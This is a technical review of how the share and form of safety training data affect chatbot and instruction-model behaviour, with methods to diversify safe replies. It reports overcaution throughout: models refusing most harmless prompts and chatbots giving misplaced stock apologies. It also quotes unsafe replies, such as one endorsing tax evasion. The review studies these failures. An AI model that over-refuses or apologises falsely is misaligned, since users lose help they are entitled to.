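Work on instruction-following models began with much smaller shares of safety data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) combined 20,000 everyday instructions with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. Without any safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2% to 5% of the training data, was enough to reduce harmfulness substantially.

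With 2,000 safety examples, 9% of the training data, the model gave exaggerated safety replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Standard ability tests did not reveal the problem. The score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16 with no safety data and 77.09 with 2,000 safety examples. Fifty questions are too few to find the exact proportion at which the problem starts, but enough to show that it was serious.

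The form of the safety prompts mattered as well as their number. Models trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", still followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on such instructions. Raising the share of questions would have helped less than including both forms.

Meta's researchers ran a larger test for *Llama 2* (2023). They held the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples, so the safety share never exceeded about 10%. Safety improved greatly as they added more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. They suggest this was because the model already had enough helpfulness data.

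False refusals nevertheless rose. When trained with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The average score therefore reflected most conversations accurately but was nearly useless for detecting false refusals.

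The best proportion may also depend on model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a comparison of many mixes in which models with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than models with 70 billion to reach similar safety. Testing mixes on a small model can save money by ruling out bad ones, but the best proportion for the small model may be too high for a larger one.

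### Recent sweeps

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested several shares of safety data on five models that can use Arabic. They tested the models on 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones, and an automatic judge decided whether each answer was a refusal. When trained on refusals alone, three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps (320 examples), and the other two did so within 30 steps.

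Mixing in helpful examples prevented this collapse. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Before | 30% refusals | 20% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19 / 86 | 28 / 95 | 26 / 95 | 18 / 92 |
| Fanar | 29 / 75 | not tested | 13 / 87 | 9 / 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11 / 80 | 36 / 95 | 35 / 96 | 26 / 93 |
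| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 / 71 | 35 / 96 | 32 / 96 | 23 / 92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 70 | 31 / 96 | 28 / 96 | 19 / 92 |

Lowering the share of safety data, λ, from 30% to 20% changed little. Lowering it from 20% to 5% cut refusals of harmless prompts by about 8 to 10 percentage points in every model but Fanar, but also cut refusals of harmful prompts by 2 to 4 points. The odds λ/(1 − λ) fall by a factor of 1.7 in the first step and 4.8 in the second, which helps explain the difference.

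Even with only 5% safety data, Llama and both Qwen models refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as before training. Fanar refused fewer, because it had started out refusing so many and the helpful examples corrected that. The effect of a given share evidently depends on the model.

Zbib and colleagues warn against attributing the table's results to the share of safety data alone, because they did not equalise the amount of training, which can matter as much. On the 30% mix, ALLaM refused 40% of harmless prompts after 50 training steps but only 19% after 200, while still refusing over 92% of harmful ones.

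*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* comes closer to a controlled test, on a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of help with harmless requests in every mix, and added enough general data to make up between 10% and 60% of the total. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The model refused every harmful test prompt until general data reached 40%, after which it failed to refuse one or two.

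The later rise is weak evidence of a turning point. It amounts to two more refusals on a test of 34 harmless prompts, and the researchers ran each mix only once. They also kept the number of refusal examples fixed, so adding general data made training longer. The large drop at the start is more convincing, partly because an earlier version had shown the same effect by accident. In that version, the team increased the number of refusal examples but left the general data at 200 examples, and over-refusal nearly doubled to 50%.

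The share of safety data varied widely across these projects. Bianchi and colleagues needed 2% to 5%, four of the Arabic models did best with 5%, and the final Portuguese mix was 44% refusals. The number of safety examples varied less. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000, and the Portuguese mix had 1,539. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a search selected 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to prevent over-refusal. About a thousand distinct safety examples may be a better first guess than any particular share, although the projects differ in too many ways to make this a rule.

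### When changing the share is not enough

More safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) added safety examples while fine-tuning Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics. Safety got worse as the proportion of examples from the BeaverTails dataset rose, and the researchers suspect that these examples were noisy. A small number of examples from another dataset, Aegis, made attacks much less successful, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the few kinds of risk the Aegis examples covered.

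Narrow data can also produce broad refusals. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political prompts cut its average rate of unsafe responses on broader tests from 26% to 0.1%. But its over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, rose from 2% to 74%.

The choice of general data can matter more than its quantity. Xue and colleagues found that models still over-refused strongly when the harmless part of the training mix consisted of Alpaca's everyday instructions. Harmless examples containing the same trigger phrases as the harmful ones gave a better balance. The earlier formula for the odds of a safe reply predicts this difference.

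Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice within the safety data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) varied the ratio between prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Using more safety prompts overall raised over-refusal only slightly. A developer should therefore record this ratio separately from λ.

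Models that write out their reasoning can lose some of that ability as well. *Safety Tax* (2025) gave the loss its name after tests in which safety training followed reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning score. If J is the score, θ₀ the parameters before safety training and θ those after it, then

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

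Neither a falling nor a steady J would indicate whether the model wrongly refuses questions on other subjects, as the BoolQ scores in the LLaMA experiment showed. Changing the share of safety data may not be the only remedy. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

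### A small sweep

The search behind the 1,200-example mix is a good pattern to follow for a dialogue model. The researchers first narrowed the number of safety examples to 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400. They then combined each with five amounts of over-refusal data, from 600 to 1,400 examples, and kept the base model, training settings and validation set the same throughout.

1. Fix the total number of draws, so that changing the share does not also change the length of training. Mix by sampling weight and write down how often each safety example will come up.
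2. Train with safety shares of 0%, 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. Apart from the first, each step multiplies the odds by about 2.6, which covers a wide range with few runs. The 0% run shows what the general data does alone.
3. Save each model at several points in training. Track the loss separately on held-out safety and general data, because in a 2% mix the combined loss says almost nothing about safety.
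4. On validation conversations, measure unsafe replies in safety contexts, misplaced apologies in ordinary contexts that resemble them, and response diversity in plainly ordinary contexts. Use a few hundred of each. At a rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 34 conversations and 3.4 with 300.
5. Keep the two best shares and vary the number of harmless look-alikes in the general data.
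6. Repeat the best two mixes with three random seeds, then run the winner once on test conversations that played no part in the choice.

Developers should decide how they will choose the proportion before they see the results. Zbib and colleagues required a model to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts and then took the version that refused the fewest harmless ones. For a chatbot, the developer could set a maximum rate of unsafe replies and, among the models that meet it, choose the one with the fewest misplaced apologies, as long as its replies in ordinary contexts are about as diverse as those of the model trained without safety data. If two models differ by less than the margin of error, the one trained on a lower share of safety data will probably give more varied replies. If no model meets the limit, better safety data or a separate guard is likely to help more than raising the share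 further.

The safety requirement should reflect the harm an unsafe reply could do, because a strict one can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. When Zbib and colleagues raised theirs from 90% to 95%, these refusals rose by 8 to 23 percentage points in four models, and no version of Fanar met the requirement. They also caution that an answer that isn't a refusal may still be safe. Of 44 such answers to harmful prompts that people checked, 25 were harmful, while others were confused or steered the user somewhere safer. A chatbot that responds tactfully to an insult without apologising should count as a success.

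If the rule is applied to the Reddit results of Xu and colleagues, with flagged replies limited to 2% and canned replies kept as low as possible, it selects a weight of 0.3 for the fixed sentence and 1.5 for the change of subject, the same weights they chose. With a limit of 2.5%, it would select 0.2 for the fixed sentence, and canned replies in ConvAI2 would drop from 1.2% to 0.2%. Checking models with weights close to the selected one takes little time and can show where a slightly looser limit would greatly reduce canned replies.

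## What blended training gained and what it cost

Ung and colleagues trained BlenderBot to answer complaints far more politely, with little measurable decline in its small talk, but most of the polite answers were nearly the same apology. They did not report how the model behaves when trained without the general data, so the benefit of blending is partly inferred.

The researchers fine-tuned two chatbots, BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters and DialoGPT with 345 million, giving equal weight to SaFeRDialogues and BlendedSkillTalk (BST) without its personas. They also trained a copy of DialoGPT on BST alone. They tested the models on 788 conversations from SaFeRDialogues, each ending in a complaint, and on ordinary conversations from BST.

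### Better answers to complaints

The safety classifier from Xu and colleagues accepted 76.0% of BlenderBot's replies to complaints before the training and all of them afterwards. In the first version of the paper, the figures were 95.2% and 99.9%, so the final rate is well supported but the size of the gain is not.

Because a safe reply can still ignore the complaint, the researchers had people sort at least 200 replies from each model into attacks, evasions, apologies and anything else, with three people judging each reply. Arguing back counted as an attack, and accepting the criticism counted as an apology even without the word "sorry". Each model trained without SaFeRDialogues apologised in at most about 19% of its replies, compared with about 90% for the blended BlenderBot.

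In the tax-evasion conversation from SaFeRDialogues, the original BlenderBot answered the objection with "I don't think it's illegal if you don't get caught" and added that it did so all the time. The blended model apologised, said it hadn't realised this was illegal, and thanked the other person. The original model sometimes apologised too, but its most common apologies came with an excuse, such as saying it was only trying to be funny.

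Judges then compared pairs of replies to the same complaint and chose the one more likely to lead to a civil conversation. They preferred the blended BlenderBot to the original by 83 to 17, and the blended DialoGPT to the copy trained on BST alone by 86 to 14. The DialoGPT result is better evidence that the safety data helped, because both copies were trained on the same general data.

The first version of the paper has a wider set of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured the blended BlenderBot.

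| Compared with | More civil | More engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies from the dataset | 51 | 37 |
| Original BlenderBot | 79 | 56 |
| Original BlenderBot with a separate guard | 81 | 67 |
| Reddit model | 90 | 80 |

Neither the differences from the human replies nor the 56 to 44 result for engagingness was statistically significant. The guarded chatbot had done best in the hostile conversations that Xu and colleagues tested, but it did badly here, where changing the subject leaves the complaint unanswered.

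Length accounts for some of the blended model's success against people. Its replies had to be at least 20 tokens long, while a worker could write just "sorry for that". In a related test, judges preferred a model trained on the unvetted replies to the human ones by 61 to 39. Among the 101 pairs in which the human reply met the model's minimum length, judges preferred the human replies by 58 to 42, but this difference was not significant. Length cannot explain the blended model's win over the original BlenderBot, which had the same minimum.

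In the same test, the model trained on all the collected replies beat the original BlenderBot by 81 to 19, about the same margin as the model trained on the vetted set. Vetting had removed the 30% of replies that the checkers did not think would make the conversation more civil. The test did not compare these two models directly, so this is only weak evidence that vetting was unnecessary.

Kim and colleagues offer another rough check on what safety data adds. Their chatbot Prost and the first BlenderBot started from the same model pretrained on Reddit and shared several general training datasets, but only Prost trained on ProsocialDialog. When both replied to offensive messages from Reddit, BlenderBot agreed with 24.2% of them and Prost with 7.3%. A classifier marked 19.6% of BlenderBot's replies and 6.0% of Prost's as offensive.

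Prost hardly disagreed more often than BlenderBot, though (14.8% against 14.0%). Neutral replies replaced most of the lost agreement, and Kim and colleagues warn that such replies can seem to condone the remark. A version of Prost that wrote out a social rule before replying disagreed 38.7% of the time. The classifier also marked 19.3% of that version's replies as offensive, probably in part because a reply condemning an insult may repeat its words.

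A more basic limitation of the apologies is that the model learns nothing from the complaint it answers, as Ung and colleagues point out. It can promise to reflect on a sexist remark and then repeat it in the next conversation. Ung and colleagues wanted to encourage users to keep giving feedback, which developers could later use for training, but the promise is false until someone does that training.

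### The cost in ordinary conversation

On BST conversations without personas, BlenderBot's perplexity on human replies rose from 11.6 to 11.8, and its F1 fell from 0.164 to 0.160. Both measures got slightly worse. The share of its replies containing "sorry" rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. Over 788 replies, that would be an increase from 37 to 48, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The replies suggest that some of the increase was real. The researchers listed the models' most common replies to 788 ordinary conversations. The original BlenderBot never gave the same reply twice. The blended model used seven replies more than once, and these accounted for 15 of the 788 replies (1.9%). In three of the seven, the model apologises for causing offence or discomfort, for example "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to make you feel uncomfortable." In a fourth, it thanks the user, wishes them a great day and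 proposes a new subject.

Seven replies were repeated, for 15 uses in total, so six were used twice and one was used three times. The three apologies therefore account for six or seven uses, more than half of the apparent increase of eleven. BST contains little that anyone would object to, so most of these apologies were probably misplaced. If the model gives such a reply 0.8% of the time, one will appear in about 6% of conversations with seven bot replies.

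In every other respect, variety in ordinary contexts survived. The usage counts give an effective number of replies of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{788^2}{773 \times 1^2 + 6 \times 2^2 + 1 \times 3^2} \approx 770$$

out of a possible 788. The blended DialoGPT did slightly worse. It repeated 13 replies, which made up 5.5% of its total, and four of the 13 apologised for something the bot had said.

Judges found no significant change in how engaging BlenderBot was. This is limited evidence, partly because the researchers collected only 45 conversations with the blended model. If judges compared each conversation once, the blended model would have had to lose about 67% of the comparisons for the loss to be significant. The original model also chatted with personas and sometimes a set topic, while the blended model had neither, and this difference could have masked a small loss or gain.

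BST was also an easy test for leakage because the model had just trained on similar conversations. The same was true of ConvAI2 in the experiments with canned replies. Testing on BST could not have revealed misplaced apologies like the one in the voting-rights exchange.

### One apology with several endings

Blending did not repair the collapse in safety contexts, where the blended BlenderBot's five most common replies made up 82% or 85% of the total, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. The effective number of replies also depends on how this share divides among the five, which the paper does not give. It is largest if they are equally common, so

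$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{5 \times (0.85/5)^2} = \frac{5}{0.85^2} \approx 6.9$$

At 82%, the upper limit is 7.4. The remaining replies are too rare to change either figure much. If one of the five was far more common than the others, the true number could be below 2.

The original BlenderBot's top five replies made up 4% of its total, so the same kind of reasoning puts its effective number of replies above 100. The blended DialoGPT's top five made up 60%, so its effective number is at most about 14.

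Reading the five replies makes the collapse look worse. All of them begin "I'm sorry, I see it now" and go on to thank the user for letting the bot know. The first two differ only by a space after a hyphen. The others replace the closing promise to "reflect on that" with a promise to reflect on "it", a promise not to do it again, or an offer to talk about something else. Counting the first two as one reply lowers the limit to about 5. Counting only how each reply begins lowers it to

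$$N_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{1}{0.82^2} \approx 1.5$$

This last figure is closest to what a user would notice. A user who complained twice would very likely get the same apology both times, perhaps with a different ending.

The workers who wrote the training replies varied their wording far more than the model did. Their most common three-word sequence, "I am sorry", appeared in 9% of replies, "letting me know" in 4%, and "I'm sorry, I" in 2%. Each of the model's top five replies contains both "letting me know" and "I'm sorry, I", so the model used "letting me know" at least 20 times as often as the workers did.

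Ung and colleagues answer that top-k or nucleus sampling would have varied the wording. They are probably right, because a model that had learned the human frequencies well would begin only a small fraction of its sampled replies with "I'm sorry, I". But beam search cannot fully explain the repetition, because the same model with the same search gave nearly 770 effective replies in ordinary contexts. The complaints must also have been similar enough to the model that one apology was the most probable reply to nearly all of them.

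Switching from beam search to sampling to vary the apologies would also affect ordinary conversation. If the model gives apologies a combined probability of 5% in a typical chat about hobbies, users might never see an apology with beam search but would see one in about every 20 replies with sampling. A developer who makes the switch should therefore count the misplaced apologies again.

The experiment is easy to repeat because Ung and colleagues released the dataset and the blended BlenderBot. Sampling one reply to each of the 788 complaints would show how much of the uniformity comes from decoding and provide the individual counts missing from the paper.

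### A broader blend, tested with sampling

Meade and colleagues tested their blend of two safety datasets and three general ones on OPT-6.7B, using about 1,000 messages from the validation part of DiaSafety, a collection of messages that can provoke unsafe replies. They generated replies of 20 to 64 tokens with nucleus sampling, choosing each token from the smallest set with a combined probability above 0.85.

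The paper compares the blended model with three other methods. One adds ten safe conversations to the unchanged model's prompt, chosen from ProsocialDialog for their similarity to the user's message. Self-Debias also leaves the model unchanged, but uses the model's own estimate of which words are toxic to make those words less likely. Director trains the model together with a safety classifier, which lowers the probability of toxic tokens as the model writes.

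| Method | Safe replies | Self-BLEU | Relevance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged OPT-6.7B | 57.8% | 7.2 | 88.0 | 42.9% |
| Blended training | 74.2% | 4.3 | 73.5 | 41.9% |
| Ten safe examples in the prompt | 77.6% | 12.5 | 87.0 | 69.1% |
| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 3.0 | 85.4 | 51.8% |
| Director | 79.8% | 8.0 | 72.0 | 43.0% |

The first column comes from Xu and colleagues' classifier. Relevance is the percentage of replies that another classifier labeled as following from the user's message. For the win rate, GPT-3.5 chose the better of two replies, taking into account how helpful, relevant, detailed and respectful they were.

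Blended training made OPT safer and, judging by its lower Self-BLEU, perhaps more varied. The gain in variety is uncertain because the difference in Self-BLEU was 2.9, not much more than the blended model's standard deviation of 2.0 across three random seeds. Still, OPT showed no sign of the collapse that happened in BlenderBot.

This somewhat supports the argument that sampling would help, but the two experiments differ in other ways. DiaSafety's messages are provocations rather than complaints about the bot, so a model is less likely to answer them with the stock apology from SaFeRDialogues. The OPT blend also included ProsocialDialog, which has far more varied replies than SaFeRDialogues and more training conversations (about 42,000 versus 6,305).

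The loss of relevance is more worrying. When a user asked whether the model really believed in the genetic inferiority of Black people, unchanged OPT denied believing it but then claimed to have statistics that proved it. The blended model called the question a bit racist and proposed "an intervention for this friend", although nobody had mentioned a friend. That reply is safe and unusual, so it would raise both the safety and variety scores, but it makes little sense. Some of the blended model's extra variety may come from replies like this.

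Relevance fell by about 15 points with the two methods that trained the model, and by no more than 3 with the two that left it unchanged. Safe target replies probably did not cause the larger drop, because Director lost just as much relevance without them. Fine-tuning OPT on short, simple conversations might have been enough to cause it. Meade and colleagues did not test a copy trained only on the three general datasets, which would have helped to check this.

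Safe examples in the prompt gave the best overall result here but made replies somewhat less varied, raising Self-BLEU from 7.2 to 12.5. In a separate test on OPT-30B, such examples also lengthened replies from an average of 22 words to 31, and longer replies have more chances to overlap. The model seems to learn a general manner from the examples more than how to choose a suitable answer. Its replies stayed about as safe when the researchers swapped the safe replies among the example conversations, so that many no longer fit.

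Putting ten examples in the prompt did no visible harm in ordinary conversations. F1 for OPT-13B rose slightly, from 11.0 to 11.6, and the share of safe replies from OPT-6.7B rose from 83.2% to 89.9%. But the comparison of all the methods used only DiaSafety, so it does not show whether the blended model still chatted normally.

The ranking also depends on the detector. Perspective API rated as safe 94.5% of the blended model's replies and 89.3% of those from the model with examples in its prompt, which reverses the order in the table. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective gives worse scores to replies that discuss an offensive remark in order to reject it.

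Human judges compared replies from OPT-30B, prompted with examples, with those from the 30-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which had SaFeRDialogues in its training blend. On DiaSafety, they found OPT's replies more engaging 55% of the time and BlenderBot's 22%, with the rest ties. They also preferred OPT for social responsibility, by 62% to 11%. These results are weak evidence against SaFeRDialogues itself, because it teaches a model to accept criticism of its own words, not to answer someone else's insult.

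### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of blending requires a model trained on the safety data alone. The DialoGPT experiment includes three of the four models needed for a complete design.

| | Without BST | With BST |
|---|---|---|
| **Without SaFeRDialogues** | Original DialoGPT | Trained on BST alone |
| **With SaFeRDialogues** | No reported result in ordinary conversation | Blended model |

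Comparing the two models in the right-hand column shows what the safety data added. We can't tell what the general data saved, because that requires comparing the two models in the bottom row, and nobody has published results for the one trained on SaFeRDialogues alone. Ung and colleagues reasonably predicted that such training "would lead to" far too many apologies, but neither the main text nor the appendices of their paper report a run. Meade and colleagues later cited this prediction as something the earlier team "found", and gave it as their reason for adding general data.

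The first version of the paper describes fine-tuning DialoGPT on SaFeRDialogues and mentions BST only in connection with BlenderBot. If DialoGPT did train on the safety data alone, the researchers could have used it to test how such training affects ordinary conversation, but they reported only its replies to complaints. Judges found these replies more civil and more engaging than the original DialoGPT's, by 88 to 12 in each case.

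The persona experiment is a partial substitute for testing a model trained without general data. When only the general data had personas, about 15% of the model's replies in general conversation contained a misplaced "sorry". That is a serious fault, but a model trained without general data might well apologise much more often, because the persona version had still practised ordinary replies.

Later dialogue work does not fill the gap either. In *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, Das and Srihari (2024) fine-tuned four models, including BlenderBot and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on ProsocialDialog and then on Empathetic Dialogues. They report that a model trained this way can carry negative patterns from the safety data into casual conversation. This is notable because the general data came last, and in other experiments that order tends to erase safety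 training.

However, their evidence for this claim is an example. They also counted unsafe replies among 500 per setting, but that count doesn't measure how often the models criticised somebody who had done nothing wrong. The classifier used for the count agreed only moderately with people, with kappa values between 0.48 and 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement). Every model went through both stages, so the study has no safety-only model for comparison.

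*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a successor to BlenderBot 3 trained to produce safe replies itself. Its developers write that a model may still give too many safe replies even when the training messages vary in wording. Like the results above, this suggests that leakage can occur even with a broad blend, but it does not show how bad leakage would be without one.

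The best evidence that general data is necessary comes from newer models trained to refuse. The five models that Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone soon refused most harmless prompts, and mixing in helpful examples prevented this. In SaFeRDialogues, as in their refusal data, every example calls for the same kind of reply and none shows when to withhold it, so training on it alone would very likely harm small talk. The amount of harm is harder to predict, because an apology fits some ordinary messages and BlenderBot was trained on BST before the safety data.

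A direct test would need only the public dataset and a copy of the original BlenderBot. A developer could train one copy on SaFeRDialogues, one on BST and one on both, then collect replies to BST conversations and to ordinary conversations from an unrelated source. If the two datasets are weighted equally, the blended copy gets half as many safety examples per step as the safety-only copy, so a fair comparison would give both the same total number of safety examples. If "sorry" appears in about 6% of the safety-only copy's ordinary replies, as it did in the blended one's, then BST contributed very little, whereas a rate of 50% would mean that blending prevented most of the damage.

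## Making the safe replies themselves more varied

General data kept the blended BlenderBot's small talk varied, but the model still answered nearly every complaint with the same apology. A developer can change how the program picks a reply, which safe replies the model learns from, or how training scores them. The first option takes the least work because it needs no new training.

### Sampling and its risk

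Beam search keeps most of a model's possible replies from appearing, including the bad ones. Suppose that, in reply to a complaint, a model assigns 30% probability to a stock apology and 1% to each of 70 other replies, two of which are insults. Switching from beam search to sampling raises the effective number of replies from 1 to 10.3, but one reply in 50 is then an insult.

A lower temperature reduces the risk but also reduces variety. If we treat each whole reply as a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The insults fall to 0.2%, but the stock apology rises to 93% and the effective number drops to 1.2. Temperature acts only on a reply's probability, so lowering it suppresses unusual safe replies along with the insults.

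A safety classifier can tell insults from other replies. The program samples a reply, discards it if the classifier flags it, and samples again. If the classifier catches four-fifths of the insults and flags nothing else, about 0.4% of the replies that reach users are insults, and the effective number stays near 10. The program generates only 1.6% more replies, though it must also run the classifier on each one.

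Anyone who switches to sampling should test several replies per conversation, because a small risk in each reply adds up. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via the Diversity of Toxic Samples*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 continuations for each of 5,000 text prompts. GPT2-Large, an older OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 23.1% of the prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would be about 1% per continuation. The researchers did not run beam search, so it is unclear how much of the risk came from sampling.

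### Several safe replies in place of a template

Sampling can only bring out variety that the model has learned. In *Healing Unsafe Dialogue Responses with Weak Supervision Signals*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose TEMP, a method for finding varied safe replies in existing conversations without asking people to write them. They assume that unsafe replies are rare and unlike one another, so most replies in any large group of similar ones are safe. The method has four steps.

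1. Group the replies in the training data by the subject of the conversation.
2. Within each subject, group the replies again by their own meaning.
3. For each original reply, draw replacements from the groups on the same subject, favouring the large groups.
4. Train a small model to turn the original reply into the replacements, with several targets for each original.

The third step uses a softmax to favour large groups, giving a group with share s of the replies a weight of $e^{s/\tau}$. Suppose three groups hold 70%, 25% and 5% of the replies, and the smallest is unsafe. With τ = 0.2, the program draws from them 87%, 9% and 3.4% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it draws from the unsafe group only 0.15% of the time, but from the smaller safe group only 1.1% of the time. Lowering τ, like lowering the temperature in decoding, removes rare safe replies along with rare unsafe ones.

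Liang and colleagues also tried using a safety classifier to remove unsafe replies before the grouping. They compared this method with a fixed template for replacing flagged replies, using the DiaSafety collection of provocations. The table gives the results with a classifier trained on BAD.

| Model and replacement | Safe replies | Distinct-2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, unchanged | 54.8% | 0.54 | 7.22 |
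| BlenderBot, template | 63.7% | 0.26 | 4.51 |
| BlenderBot, TEMP | 59.9% | 0.42 | 6.79 |
| DialoGPT, unchanged | 73.5% | 0.26 | 6.89 |
| DialoGPT, template | 73.7% | 0.22 | 5.98 |
| DialoGPT, TEMP | 76.0% | 0.25 | 6.96 |

TEMP improved BlenderBot's safety a little over half as much as the template did, and reduced distinct-2 less than half as much. Part of the distinct-2 gap comes from length, because replies averaged 4.3 words with the template and 3.2 with TEMP. But entropy, which usually rises with more text, was still much lower with the template. DialoGPT was both safer and more varied with TEMP than with the template.

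The method's safety depends heavily on how it forms the groups. The version without a classifier was tested on unsafe replies only. With a tight limit on how far apart similar replies could be, 78.2% of the replacements were safe and the entropy was 4.58. A looser limit raised the entropy to 8.10, but only 29.7% of the replacements were safe.

TEMP can also fail when unsafe replies are common. In an experiment with booking assistants, the researchers added a marker word to some training replies to represent unsafe content. When marked replies were common, one assistant, SOLOIST, produced the marker in 13.5% of dialogues. Drawing from several groups raised this to 26.8%, while always using the largest group lowered it to 2.5%.

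### Writing replies that fit only one complaint

The replies in SaFeRDialogues are already safe and varied, but many, such as the promise to reconsider in the tax-evasion example, would suit almost any complaint. A model can give a reply like this to every complaint and still do reasonably well in training.

Giving each complaint more target replies will not make the model's replies more varied if one of those targets fits every complaint. Suppose each complaint has five targets, of which one is a stock apology and four mention the specific offence. An ideal learner gives each a probability of 20%. For a new complaint, the model can reuse the stock apology word for word, but it has to divide the remaining 80% among many possible ways of describing the new offence. Beam search then returns the stock apology because it is the most likely single reply. Removing that apology from the targets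 would help more than adding another specific reply.

A better target reply names what went wrong. If someone objects to a joke about women drivers, the reply could admit that the joke blamed women in general for one person's bad parking. In the experiments on fixed refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, replies written for each harmful prompt did not turn into a fixed output, which supports this approach. Those experiments used instruction-following models, so the approach still needs testing on dialogue models.

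Readers can help find generic replies before training. For each of 100 complaints, they see five replies, the original and four written for other complaints, and try to pick the original. Readers who guess will be right 20% of the time. Replies that readers cannot match to their complaints need rewriting. Writing the replies takes the most work, although a language model can produce drafts for people to correct.

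### A loss that pushes away from unsafe replies

The ordinary training loss contains no information about which replies to avoid. Khalatbari and colleagues add that information with a contrastive loss. They first fine-tune two reference copies of the chatbot, one on unsafe messages and one on safe messages. Then they train a third copy with

$$J = w_1 L - w_2\, d(p, p_{\text{unsafe}}) + w_3\, d(p, p_{\text{safe}})$$

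L is the ordinary loss, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ weight the three terms. The model being trained gives the next-token probabilities p, and the two frozen reference copies give $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$ for the same conversation. The first term keeps the reply fluent and relevant. The second lowers J as the model moves away from the unsafe copy, and the third lowers J as the model approaches the safe copy.

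The distance d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions with their average m:

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and never exceeds 1, so the second term cannot grow without limit and overwhelm the others.

Suppose only two next words are possible. The safe copy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the unsafe copy gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the model in training gives 0.5 each. The model's distance from each copy is then 0.147, so with equal weights the last two terms cancel. If the model moves to 0.8 and 0.2, its distance from the safe copy falls to 0.014 and its distance from the unsafe copy rises to 0.397. The two terms now contribute −0.38, so training favours the move.

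Khalatbari and colleagues tested the loss with and without each of its two new terms, using a small version of BlenderBot.

| Training | Toxicity | Different words per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the unsafe copy only | 1.27 | 17.2 |
| Towards the safe copy only | 1.23 | 17.7 |
| Both terms | 0.61 | 17.4 |

The full loss roughly halved toxicity compared with plain tuning on safe data, which had a toxicity of 1.16. Neither new term achieved this alone. The full loss did not improve variety within a reply, for which plain tuning scored 18.0, but the difference is too small to show that it reduced variety, because its score had a reported spread of 2.3.

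This result is unsurprising because nothing in the loss rewards variety. The third term could even reduce variety. If the safe copy gives only a few different apologies, a model that moves towards it will learn the same ones.

The paper reports better diversity across conversations, but it measures only how often the model uses the canned changes of subject it had learned from BAD. That rate fell to zero, but a model that replaced all of them with one new apology would also score zero, so the result does not rule out collapse. The method needs two extra models in memory during training, but no extra resources when the chatbot runs.

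### FlatGD and the missing diversity scores

Khalatbari, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-Aware Gradient Descent for Safe Conversational AI*, added another term to the contrastive loss to make it work better on unfamiliar kinds of toxicity. Their method, FlatGD, penalises the size of the safety loss's gradient, which is large where a small change in the parameters would change the loss a lot. The aim is to find parameters where the loss stays low even if they shift slightly, in the hope that it will also stay low on different conversations.

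The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot on BAD, ProsocialDialog and a third safety dataset. They generated five replies to each conversation and estimated how often at least one of the five was toxic.

| Training | BAD | ProsocialDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Safe examples only | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| Contrastive loss | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| FlatGD | 5.1% | 3.8% |

These are large gains in safety, but the paper does not show what happened to variety. The researchers counted the different words and word pairs in replies and divided each count by reply length, but they published only "trade-off factors" that combine these results with toxicity. A factor can improve while variety gets worse. For example, with equal weights, if toxicity falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the loss of variety rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the factor improves from 0.20 to 0.15.

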